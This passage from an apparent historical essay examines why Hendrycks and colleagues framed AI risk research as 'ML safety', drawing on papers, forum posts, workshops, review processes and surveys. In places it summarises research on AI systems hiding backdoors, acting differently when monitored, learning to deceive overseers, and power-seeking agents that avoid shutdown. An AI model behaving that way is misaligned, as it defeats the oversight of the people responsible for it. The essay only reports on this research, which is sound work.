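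The connection between planted backdoors and real hidden behavior may be weak, and Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks listed objections to it themselves in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth post in their 2022 forum series Pragmatic AI Safety. Most existing backdoors only make a classifier give the wrong label. Real hidden behavior could be more complicated, and a system might hide it in a way no human attacker would, so methods for finding planted backdoors might miss it. Woodside and Hendrycks still favored the work as a starting point. They also noted that few people associated the field with safety, so there was a chance to steer it toward existential risk and to give safety researchers a career path.

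The reasons for several other problems differ in the same way:

| Problem | Reason in the roadmap | Reason in the newsletter note |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in rare events | Self-driving cars misread unusual stop signs, and trading programs can crash a market | A powerful system that meets something new could start to optimize for the wrong thing |
| Honest outputs | People who monitor a model need an accurate picture of what it knows | Honest models would make many treacherous turns avoidable |
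| Deciding which values to pursue | New technology raises new ethical questions, for example if people talk mostly to chatbots | Humanity could lock in bad values, or spread an existing moral catastrophe "across the cosmos" |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers could damage power grids or take over the software around an ML system | Advanced models could leak and spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

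So worried readers heard about a purpose that ML researchers mostly did not, which is one sign of euphemism. But the roadmap's reasons are true, and they would justify the research even if nobody had thought of a treacherous turn. The technical problem is also the same in both versions, so a researcher who built a better backdoor detector to protect office buildings would have done what Hendrycks was asking for. Hendrycks also published his explanation where any ML researcher could read it, which suggests he was not trying to hide it.

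### Traces of existential risk in the roadmap

The roadmap was more open than Hendrycks's account of it might suggest. In its section on unexpected capabilities, he and his co-authors wrote that future systems might acquire "covert behavior" without anyone intending it. They cited simulated digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored and behave differently afterwards, and Volkswagen, which built cars that evaded emissions tests. They added that an advanced ML agent might learn to deceive people simply because deception helped it win their approval, and that if it could plan well, it might also hide this from its monitors. This comes very close to describing a treacherous turn, but it leaves out the ending, in which people lose control.

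The roadmap also describes other ideas from the alignment literature in different terms. Alignment researchers worry about "inner optimization", the possibility that training a system on one goal produces a system that pursues another. The roadmap approaches this through systems theory and an old rule about large organizations, "intrasystem goals come first", which means that the parts of a system pursue their own goals ahead of its official one. Hendrycks told newsletter readers that he and his coauthors chose this approach because they expected others to find it more convincing. The roadmap mentions self-preservation and power-seeking, which are central to most arguments about losing control of AI, only in part of one sentence near the end of its section on alignment.

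In one case, the organizers fully explained why work on adversarial attacks is also work on keeping a powerful optimizer from exploiting a flawed measure of human values. Suppose one neural network has learned to score outcomes by how much people would value them, and another system tries to get the highest score. The second system has an incentive to find inputs that the first scores too highly, just as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier. Hendrycks pointed newsletter readers to the page.

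The plainest traces are in the appendix. There the authors rated twelve problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. The scale for importance has three levels:

1. Progress on the problem reduces the risk of catastrophes.
2. Progress directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes".
3. Progress directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes".

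The authors rated all twelve problems by their effect on permanent catastrophes, a criterion close to the definition of existential risk. None received the lowest rating, and five received the highest, including anomaly detection and hidden model functionality, the heading that covers backdoors. In another appendix table, they marked all twelve as relevant to "Future Risks", meaning the medium- and long-term challenges that future systems and institutions will face.

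An ML researcher who read only the main text could easily have taken the roadmap for a paper about reliability and security with a few speculative passages. Readers of the appendix would have known that the authors were thinking about irreversible disasters, though not which ones. In the blog preview, Hendrycks did not mention permanent catastrophe. He covered robustness, monitoring and alignment through examples such as a boat-racing program that scored points by going the wrong way and crashing.

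### What they wrote in 2022

In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks were more explicit about their audience. They opened their fifth forum post by saying that the roadmap was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" if it had dealt with existential risk at length. They offered the post as a supplement that covered many of the same areas but gave existential risk as the reason. Anomaly detectors, for instance, might scan hospitals for new pathogens or watch for rogue AI systems. They also included the objection that by the time a detector notices a rogue system, "we are already dead".

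In the same post, they sometimes considered how a topic would sound to other researchers. They predicted that more people would soon work on honest AI because the idea of "faithful outputs" was "a very easy sell to the ML community". They also listed criticisms of their work on moral decision-making. One was that linking alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers, so people should talk about "task preferences" instead. They did not endorse that criticism, and they kept the word "moral".

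Earlier in the series they had gone further and called "safety" and "value alignment" "generally toxic words" in the ML field. They thought "safety" was becoming more acceptable because researchers had begun to associate it with respectable subjects such as uncertainty, robustness to attacks and reliability. When a reader questioned the claim, the reply was that it rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field. This passage is as close as the organizers came to discussing the name. It suggests that they cared about what people associated with "safety", and adding "ML" might well have improved those associations. But they didn't say so themselves, and if they had mainly wanted to avoid a toxic word, they would have dropped "safety" from the title.

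TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), the forum names of Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, gave a similar reason for a new course in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*. They wrote that most existing teaching materials assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and that anyone who wanted to bring in more ML researchers could not assume this. The course still covered the subject, and the announcement listed explaining "existential risk considerations" among the course's purposes. Existential risk came in the last part, after a review of deep learning, hazard analysis and the four areas of the roadmap, along with an assignment that encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves.

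The students heard the whole argument explicitly, but only after weeks of technical material, when they could compare it with research they understood. A skeptic could call this a gentler way to persuade them. It is also a normal way to teach a controversial topic, and it gives students better grounds for rejecting the argument.

The workshop that Hendrycks and others organized for NeurIPS that year used the name "ML safety" and openly discussed existential risk. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, described it as the first workshop at a top ML conference, as far as the organizers knew, to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The organizers offered 100,000 dollars in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about it. They probably did not choose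 the name to conceal the subject, since they used it for an event that paid ML researchers to write about extinction. The prizes fit better with Hendrycks's plan, in the newsletter note, to reward safety work with prestige.

### Existential risk in an academic paper

The academic paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) then put "X-Risk" in its title and discussed the subject throughout, which the roadmap had avoided doing. It was a guide for researchers who wanted to analyze how their own work affected such risks, and it included a worksheet.

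They took most of their tools from safety engineering. The central one is a rough formula for the risk from a given hazard:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical company can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build its plant far from towns (exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika matched an area of research to each term. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

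They then divided the right-hand side by "Ability to Cope", because a society that recovers well from accidents faces less risk. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so they concluded that the risk of one is "limitlessly great". They had already said that the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, so this infinite risk is more an illustration than a calculated result.

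Their other tool measures reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines of reliability, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most products reach a point where more reliability isn't worth the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that this point never comes for existential risks, since a single failure is permanent. If such catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes a civilization last ten times as long on average.

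They remained cautious, calling the long-term risks "speculative" and writing that views on them "fall across the spectrum". They noted that many people thought the probability low, with some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century. Some of the eight hazards they described don't require a rogue machine. For example, people could become so dependent on AI that they can no longer govern themselves. The paper shows that by 2022 Hendrycks was willing to discuss existential risk under his own name in an academic format. It doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the roadmap's audience, because the paper was for people who already wanted to analyze the risk, while the roadmap was meant to attract people who might not.

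### Both names at once

Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper divided research on "AI safety" into the same four areas that the roadmap had grouped under the name "ML safety". The workshop announcement used "ML Safety" as "the umbrella term" for these areas. For Hendrycks, at least, the two names could cover the same research.

The organizers often used both "ML safety" and "AI safety" in one text. In *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) told forum readers that the program would prepare undergraduates for "empirical AI safety research". That autumn, the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* advertised an eight-week online version of the course on the same forum. The title used "AI Safety", but the program was called "Introduction to ML Safety", and the words "for advertising" appeared beside the link to its website. An announcement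 for the next round, in early 2023, used both terms in its title, *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety course*.

The organizers fairly consistently used "AI safety" to explain what their programs were for when they wrote on the forum, where most readers knew the term, and "ML safety" to name the programs, which they hoped would attract machine learning students. The label "for advertising" fits this pattern well, though it may only have meant that this was the link to send to friends. Outsiders could still see the older term, because the Center for AI Safety ran the program under its own name. The introductory track also promised to familiarize newcomers with the discussion of existential risk.

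A simpler explanation is that "AI safety" may have been the name of the whole field and "ML safety" the name of the empirical part that the course taught. The phrase "empirical ML-based AI safety" in the course announcement suggests this. The explanation fits most of these cases, but it fits less well with the 2022 paper, where the four areas together made up "AI safety".

### No direct statement about "ML"

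These explanations concern the wording of a paper, the design of a course, or the readers the organizers hoped to reach, not the decision to write "ML" where others wrote "AI". Hendrycks explained why "AGI" was missing from the roadmap, but "AGI" and "AI" are different terms, and many ML researchers who disliked the first used the second every day. It is reasonable to infer that his concern about alienating readers also explains the title, but his remarks don't establish this.

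His forum comments don't settle the question either. When someone proposed that "AI safety" meant preventing major harm from misaligned systems, Dan H replied that this was an unusual way to separate it from "alignment". He compared the proposal to the distinction engineers make between stopping an accident and limiting the damage, and said nothing about "ML safety". In another comment, he wrote that he had found the Bay Area's EA community "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk since he began his doctorate in Berkeley, partly because its members tended to theorize about deep learning when they should have been running experiments. That would be a motive for wanting a separate name, but he added, "I do hope AI safety outgrows EA", still using the older name for the field.

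The organizers may have explained their choice of words outside the posts. Hendrycks has given long interviews, including a conversation of more than two and a half hours on The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. Woodside, Steinhardt or Carlini could have mentioned the reason in a talk or a comment. A clear statement from any of them would be stronger evidence than everything that can be inferred from the wording of the posts.

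## Whether the wording was aimed at conference reviewers

Hendrycks said in the newsletter note that he was writing for ML researchers. These are also the people who review conference papers, so it is natural to guess that he had reviewers in mind. The guess explains the name "ML safety" only if three things are true:

- Work counts in machine learning mainly when anonymous reviewers accept it.
- Reviewers in 2021 would have marked down open talk of existential risk.
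- Calling the work "ML safety" made that less likely.

Conference reviewers matter, but there is little evidence that they penalized papers for discussing existential risk, and even less that using "ML" instead of "AI" would have changed their minds.

### What reviewers decide

Authors submit papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR anonymously. Usually three or four reviewers, also anonymous, score and comment on each paper, and the authors can reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

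Woodside and Hendrycks described this system to effective altruists in 2022, in the second post of their Pragmatic AI Safety series. They wrote that papers presented only at workshops have little influence. PhD students at top universities publish a median of two papers as lead author at the top conferences over five or six years. A student who picks a topic that reviewers dislike can therefore lose half the publication record she needs to get a job. Anyone who wants thousands of new safety researchers, as Hendrycks did, has to offer them topics that can pass peer review.

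ML researchers post papers online months before a conference publishes them, so a paper can become well known without any reviewer's approval. Hendrycks and colleagues released the roadmap as a preprint. No conference seems to have published it, and it is unclear whether they submitted it to one. It proposes problems instead of reporting experiments, so it would have been an odd submission under any title. If its wording helped with reviewers at all, it probably helped later authors, who could cite a respectable paper when explaining why their own problem mattered.

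Woodside and Hendrycks complained that reviewers prefer complicated methods to simple ones that work, and that many young reviewers only want to point out errors. They also complained that the conferences reward theory, which they thought rarely had much impact any more. At ICLR 2020, reviewers' scores correlated very little with a paper's later citations after controlling for whether it was accepted. Woodside and Hendrycks still thought peer review better than the alternatives, partly because junior researchers need blunt comments from strangers.

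They criticized reviewers, but not for hostility to safety or existential risk. The remark that "safety" was a toxic word comes much later in the same post and concerns ML researchers in general. If they had thought reviewers were a special obstacle, the post was the obvious place to say so, since their readers wanted to know how to get safety research accepted in the field.

### Why nobody could have measured the effect of a name

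In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, split their reviewing committee in two and had both halves independently judge the same tenth of the submissions. Woodside and Hendrycks reported that each half rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted. The conference accepted about 22.5 percent of papers, so two committees deciding at random would have rejected 77.5 percent of each other's choices. The two halves did better than chance, but not by much. About 13 percent of the shared papers (0.225 × 0.57) were accepted only by the first half and another 13 percent only by the second, so the halves disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. Shah, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that later experiments, including one at NeurIPS 2021, also found significant disagreement.

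With this much noise, individual stories are very weak evidence that the name mattered. On the 2014 figures, one committee would have accepted about one in six of the papers that the other rejected, with no changes. So if a researcher has a paper about "AI safety" rejected, changes the term to "ML safety" and gets in at the next conference, she may credit the new name, but the paper might have got in without it.

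Statistics would not have helped much either. Suppose the milder name raised a paper's chances from 22.5 to 27.5 percent, which would matter a good deal to a student. Even if two committees reviewed every paper, each under a different name, it would take roughly 800 papers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2 percent of a few thousand to be about safety, so there were probably fewer than a hundred. The organizers could not have known whether the name helped with reviewers. They could still have believed it did, which would be enough to explain their choice, but the evidence for that belief has to come from what they wrote and did.

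### Reviewed papers that mentioned the risk

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, on a website called OpenReview. The best test of whether reviewers penalized talk of existential risk would be to compare reviews of safety papers from about 2020 to 2023, checking whether reviewers objected to the motivation and whether those who did gave lower scores. Acceptances are cruder evidence, because a reviewer can dislike a paper's introduction and still recommend the paper for its results.

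Hendrycks already had such an acceptance before the roadmap. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which he wrote with Burns and others for ICLR 2021, introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict people's moral judgments about short scenarios. The paper used the vocabulary of AI alignment in its title and in its keywords, which include "value learning" and "alignment". Steinhardt was a co-author, and so was Critch, whose research agenda of the year before had "existential" in its title. The abstract suggests fairly modest uses, such as steering what chatbots write. So Hendrycks and Steinhardt, two of the roadmap's four authors, knew from experience that this vocabulary could pass review at a top conference, at least when it came with a dataset and a practical purpose.

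Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) came closer to existential risk in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which put an argument like Omohundro's, about machines that seek resources, into mathematics. They used a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible reward functions keeps more options open. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the most rewarding, staying on is best three times out of four.

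NeurIPS accepted this in 2021, the year of the roadmap. A follow-up that NeurIPS published in 2022 went further and opened with superintelligent agents that might compete with humanity for control of the future. In both cases the main contribution was a set of theorems, which a reviewer can check without an opinion on superintelligence. Woodside and Hendrycks also thought that conferences favored theory. So we can't tell from these acceptances how reviewers would have treated the same motivation in a paper that was mostly argument.

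In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), a paper of that kind, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that an AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people because deception earned it higher reward. According to a hostile 2023 forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, ICML rejected the paper. A sympathizer said the reviewers liked it, but the chair overruled them because it was "too speculative". ICLR published it in 2024 as a position paper.

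This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that talk of AGI risk could get a paper rejected, and I.C.M.L.'s reported reason sounds like the dismissiveness that Hendrycks worried about. But the story is secondhand, and in it the anonymous reviewers supported the paper. "Too speculative" could also be a complaint about a lack of experiments, which a paper on any subject might get. The paper was rejected even though its title already contained "deep learning", a term at least as respectable among these researchers as "ML". The later acceptance doesn't show that attitudes had changed, since a different set of reviewers will often reach a different decision anyway.

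### Earlier workshop names

A name is more likely to matter for a workshop than for a paper. A researcher can publish a paper on anomaly detection without saying whether it belongs to "AI safety" or "ML safety", but people who propose a workshop have to name it. Two of the five organizers of the 2022 workshop had proposed one before.

Steinhardt helped run a series called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", which began at ICML in June 2016. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or come from an adversary. The series continued at NIPS that winter. In NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organizers said they wanted to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems" and listed four topics: robustness, awareness of changed conditions,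 adaptation and monitoring. Robustness and monitoring later became two of the four areas in the roadmap. When the workshop returned to ICML in 2017, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* kept the emphasis on self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored the NIPS edition. On CSER's website, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes the workshop's 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". The Future of Life Institute, which also works on extreme risks, was pleased that the workshop had covered long-term problems. So NIPS attendees read about reliability engineering, while readers interested in existential risk learned that the same event was about AI safety. This was five years before the roadmap, and the two descriptions differ more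 than the terms "AI safety" and "ML safety" do.

By 2019 the word "safe" had moved into the title of a workshop, Safe ML, which Krakovna co-organized at ICLR in the first year that the conference held workshops on particular topics. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, wrote that one main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organizers put both kinds of problem under shared headings, with fairness next to reward hacking and privacy next to the ability to interrupt a running system. Around 100 people came, and the invited speakers included Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke about value alignment.

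Of the 35 papers at Safe ML, Krakovna counted 5 on long-term safety or value alignment and 14 on adversarial examples. One of the five, by Krueger and colleagues, described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee and could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early. With this example, they could present a problem from alignment research without mentioning extinction. Participants in a panel discussion connected adversarial examples with flawed reward functions, as the roadmap later did, but warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones.

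The names had become more explicit over time, from "reliable" to "safe" to "safety". Steinhardt had already used a milder name than "ML safety" at both ICML and NIPS, and he and the other organizers could have used it again in 2022 if they had mainly wanted to avoid trouble with reviewers. All three names include "machine learning" or "ML", but this is normal at machine-learning conferences, so it is less likely that the organizers gave the "ML" much strategic thought, at least for the workshop.

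### The 2022 workshop

NeurIPS chooses workshops differently from how it chooses papers. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, explain that each group of organizers submitted three pages about the workshop and up to two pages listing their own names, affiliations and experience. They also supplied a list of speakers, an attendance estimate and an advertisement of at most 140 characters. Reviewers considered scientific merit and broader impact, and the chairs then tried to balance established and emerging topics. The chairs accepted 63 of 106 proposals, including the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which they scheduled for the virtual day, 9 December.

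The reviewers therefore knew who the five organizers were, and several of them had strong reputations in robustness and security. This may have helped the proposal more than any name. The chairs also accepted workshops on distribution shifts, on robustness in sequence modeling and on "trustworthy and socially responsible" machine learning, so several names for neighboring subjects were acceptable. NeurIPS kept the reviews private and sent proposers only a short summary of how reviewers had seen their proposal, so even the organizers may not know what the reviewers thought of "ML safety".

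The organizers described the workshop differently in different places. On the NeurIPS page, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance", without using the word "existential". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dan H mentioned existential risk in the second sentence. He also wrote there that interpretability research could help people understand the goals of advanced AI systems, and that alignment included making agents "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction. NeurIPS had asked for proposals that organizers could easily turn into a call for papers, so the text on its page may well resemble what the reviewers read. If so, the reviewers saw the milder version, but it was milder because it left out "existential", which the organizers could just as easily have left out of a description of a workshop on "AI safety".

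The organizers were more open with the ML researchers they hoped would submit papers. In the ML Safety Newsletter issue *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, Hendrycks said he wanted the newsletter to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". Two issues later, the newsletter announced that half of the workshop's prize money would go to papers that discussed their relevance to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". By then the organizers evidently thought these readers could tolerate such language, at least when prize money was offered.

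The workshop accepted 133 posters. Nearly thirty have some form of the word "adversarial" in their titles, and many others are about privacy, poisoned training data or detecting unfamiliar inputs. A good deal of the work came from alignment research. Alex Turner and colleagues presented a paper on avoiding side effects, Francis Ward presented one on how to define deception, and Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported an experiment in which debates failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, showed that an adversarial strategy could beat professional-level Go programs. None of the titles mentions existential risk or extinction. The workshop was larger than Safe ML in 2019 but had a similar mix of topics.

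Researchers competing for the prizes for discussing existential risk put that analysis in an appendix. Someone with a paper on adversarial patches could thus compete without changing the paper, and could drop the appendix before submitting to a conference. The organizers may have chosen this format to protect authors from less sympathetic reviewers elsewhere, or because an appendix was the easiest thing to add. Authors had little to fear at the workshop, because workshop organizers select their own papers and usually accept a larger share than the main conferences do. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), for example, reports that the center accepted 34 of 51 submissions to a later NeurIPS workshop on AI agents.

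### Whether the name opened the door

One can read the 2022 workshop as a success for the name. The organizers got a place at NeurIPS with the title "ML safety" and a description that reviewers had no reason to dislike, then used that place to pay researchers to write about existential risk.

But "AI safety" was already an acceptable term there. The 2021 NeurIPS call for papers, as reproduced by Woodside and Hendrycks, listed "AI safety" as an example of the social aspects of machine learning, along with fairness, privacy and interpretability. The roadmap appeared under the name "ML safety" that same year. Safe ML had put value alignment on its program two years earlier, and Turner and colleagues got their paper on power-seeking through full review. A workshop on "AI safety" with the same organizers and description would probably also have got in. It is much less clear whether one with "existential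 risk" in the title would have.

The Center for AI Safety later estimated that the workshop had cost about 110,000 dollars, nearly all of it prize money, and had produced 360 "quality-adjusted research years", a unit that weights a year of research by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. The center called its results tentative and thought the workshop would have been better value with 75,000 dollars less in prizes. In its model, the benefit comes from participants who shift their later research very slightly toward topics the center cares about, and a professor counts for ten research scientists. The model doesn't consider whether reviewers accept more safety papers. So the organizers seem to have valued NeurIPS mainly as a place to reach researchers who were deciding what to work on. Those researchers also review papers, but if the name was meant to reassure them, it was probably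 meant to reassure them about working on safety themselves.

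## How strong the stigma on existential-risk talk was

Hendrycks and his co-authors kept existential risk mostly implicit in the roadmap because they expected many ML researchers to dismiss it. Some researchers may have thought that AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Others may have taken the possibility seriously but expected mockery, hostile reviews or a lost job offer if they mentioned it. Researchers may also have misjudged one another. Most people in a department can be happy to discuss the risk but stay quiet because each assumes the others would laugh, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

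A researcher can think a colleague's topic is a waste of time without thinking less of the colleague, so disbelief alone isn't stigma. Leaving "extinction" out of a paper helps its author whether readers are disbelieving or hostile, so the roadmap's wording doesn't show which reaction the organizers expected. Surveys from the period measured belief fairly well but rarely included questions about whether discussing existential risk harmed researchers.

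### What researchers believed

The organizers, writing in 2021, could have consulted two surveys of people who published at NeurIPS and ICML. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016. They asked how "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to the worst of five outcomes, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

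Four months before the roadmap, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey from autumn 2019. They emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of it. Of these, 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. But Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which someone who had never thought about extinction could easily support. The roadmap presented its subject in a similar way, so the result supported the organizers' approach but did not show that they needed to avoid others.

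The 2019 survey also had a question about extremely bad outcomes, but the results were not published until June 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median probability of 2 percent among 373 respondents. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20 percent.

That summer AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeated most of the 2016 questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the two conferences in 2021, and 738 responded. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5 percent, while the mean had risen from 9 to 14 percent. Answers varied widely, with 48 percent of respondents giving the outcome at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent giving it no chance.

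AI Impacts also asked smaller groups about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent among 149 people asked whether future AI advances would cause this, and 10 percent among 162 others asked whether people's inability to control AI would cause it. These numbers are rough guesses. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Its higher median may be due to chance differences between the groups, or naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

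The most useful question for judging the organizers was about Russell's argument that a system will often set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. AI Impacts quoted this argument along with his claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Only 18 percent of respondents said the problem was not real or not important, and 58 percent called it very important or among the most important in the field. But 40 percent thought working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27 percent thought it more valuable. Many respondents therefore took the argument seriously without seeing a reason to change what they worked on. Hendrycks's plan to attract researchers with interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments suited such people, and would have done so even if nobody had been embarrassed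 to talk about extinction.

The respondents who answered zero could still have caused trouble for an author. If a quarter of all reviewers thought the risk was zero and a conference assigned reviewers at random, a paper with three reviewers would have a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.75³) of getting at least one of them, and a paper with four would have a 68 percent chance. The chance of a hostile review from this group would presumably be lower, since many would judge the paper on its results anyway. But an author might reasonably avoid the subject because of this risk, even though most researchers took it seriously.

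AI Impacts promised in its questionnaire to keep responses anonymous, so respondents had little reason to hide their worries. The survey is therefore good evidence of private opinion, but it provides very little evidence of what respondents would have told a hiring committee.

### What they thought their colleagues believed

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They reported answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

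One survey statement was that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the respondents who took a side, 36 percent agreed. Some objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and that they would have agreed with a milder one. Others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions. "Plausibly" is also vague, and a catastrophe on that scale need not involve a machine with its own goals, so not all of the 36 percent were worried about losing control of AI.

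Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on some subjects. They expected 47 percent to believe that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Their predictions about artificial general intelligence were much closer. Fifty-eight percent agreed that it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents had predicted a similar split. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the subject was controversial, and they did not single out the catastrophe statement as one that people had misjudged.

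The survey is some evidence against pluralistic ignorance, at least about AGI, since an NLP researcher in 2022 who expected a divided audience was right. But "AGI should be a priority" is a milder claim than "AI may kill everyone", and NLP researchers had seen unusually impressive progress in language models by then. The survey also came nine months after the roadmap, so it can't show what the organizers' readers assumed in 2021.

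Michael and colleagues cited fear of reviewers as one reason such beliefs matter. A young researcher might avoid an important topic because she thinks the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject her paper. They offered this as an example of what can go wrong and did not ask respondents whether it had happened to them. They also thought the survey answers lay between "objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement partly to side with a group they identify with. If so, even anonymous answers may reflect some social pressure.

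In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 submissions. The interviews covered the alignment problem and the incentives that capable systems might have to seek power or avoid shutdown. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which hosted a talk on the results, Gates also asked the researchers what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes if they could.

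Five or six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is some evidence against Hendrycks's view that arguments would not win people over, but changing a belief is easier than changing a research topic, and people who agree to a long interview are probably more open-minded than average. Most interviewees didn't seem afraid of the subject, since 83 of them let Gates share their transcripts with their names removed, though the anonymity limits what this shows about stigma.

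### Public dismissals and private caution

Leading researchers had dismissed the risk in public well before 2021. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Taken literally, this is an argument about timing, similar to the view of the 2022 respondents who thought Russell's problem was real but not urgent, but the joke also makes anyone who does worry look silly.

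In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity" in MIT Technology Review. His evidence was a poll of AI researchers about when superintelligence might arrive. In the survey Grace and colleagues had run a few months earlier, half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. The title suggested a consensus that didn't exist, though it is debatable whether a 5 percent chance of disaster counts as a threat. Someone who read only such articles could easily have underestimated how many colleagues were worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that one reason for the surveys is that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

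In 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" for Scientific American. They argued that animals evolved a drive to dominate because it helped them survive, and that AI systems have no such history. This is a substantive argument and part of ordinary scientific disagreement, though it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument about resources, which doesn't depend on instincts. LeCun has kept to his view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent and Hendrycks's as above 80 percent.

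Some well-known researchers had spoken publicly about extreme risks from AI. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, recommended a list compiled by the blogger Scott Alexander. He had included only full professors with highly cited papers and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Prominent scientists could evidently discuss the subject in 2015 without losing their standing. The list is weak evidence about doctoral students, who had more to lose and were the people the organizers most wanted to recruit.

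Researchers who kept quiet have left much less testimony. The best contemporary example is Hendrycks's explanation of the roadmap, but he was describing how he tried to persuade others and did not say he feared for his own career.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider how this affected Google. Employers in every industry put this constraint on senior staff, so his departure doesn't show that other scientists would have thought less of him for discussing them.

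Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear. He directly describes self-censorship, but only in what other people tell journalists, and he wrote five years after the roadmap. If some researchers still felt this pressure in 2026, others plausibly felt more of it in 2021, but Coxon's post can't establish that.

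### Opinion after 2021

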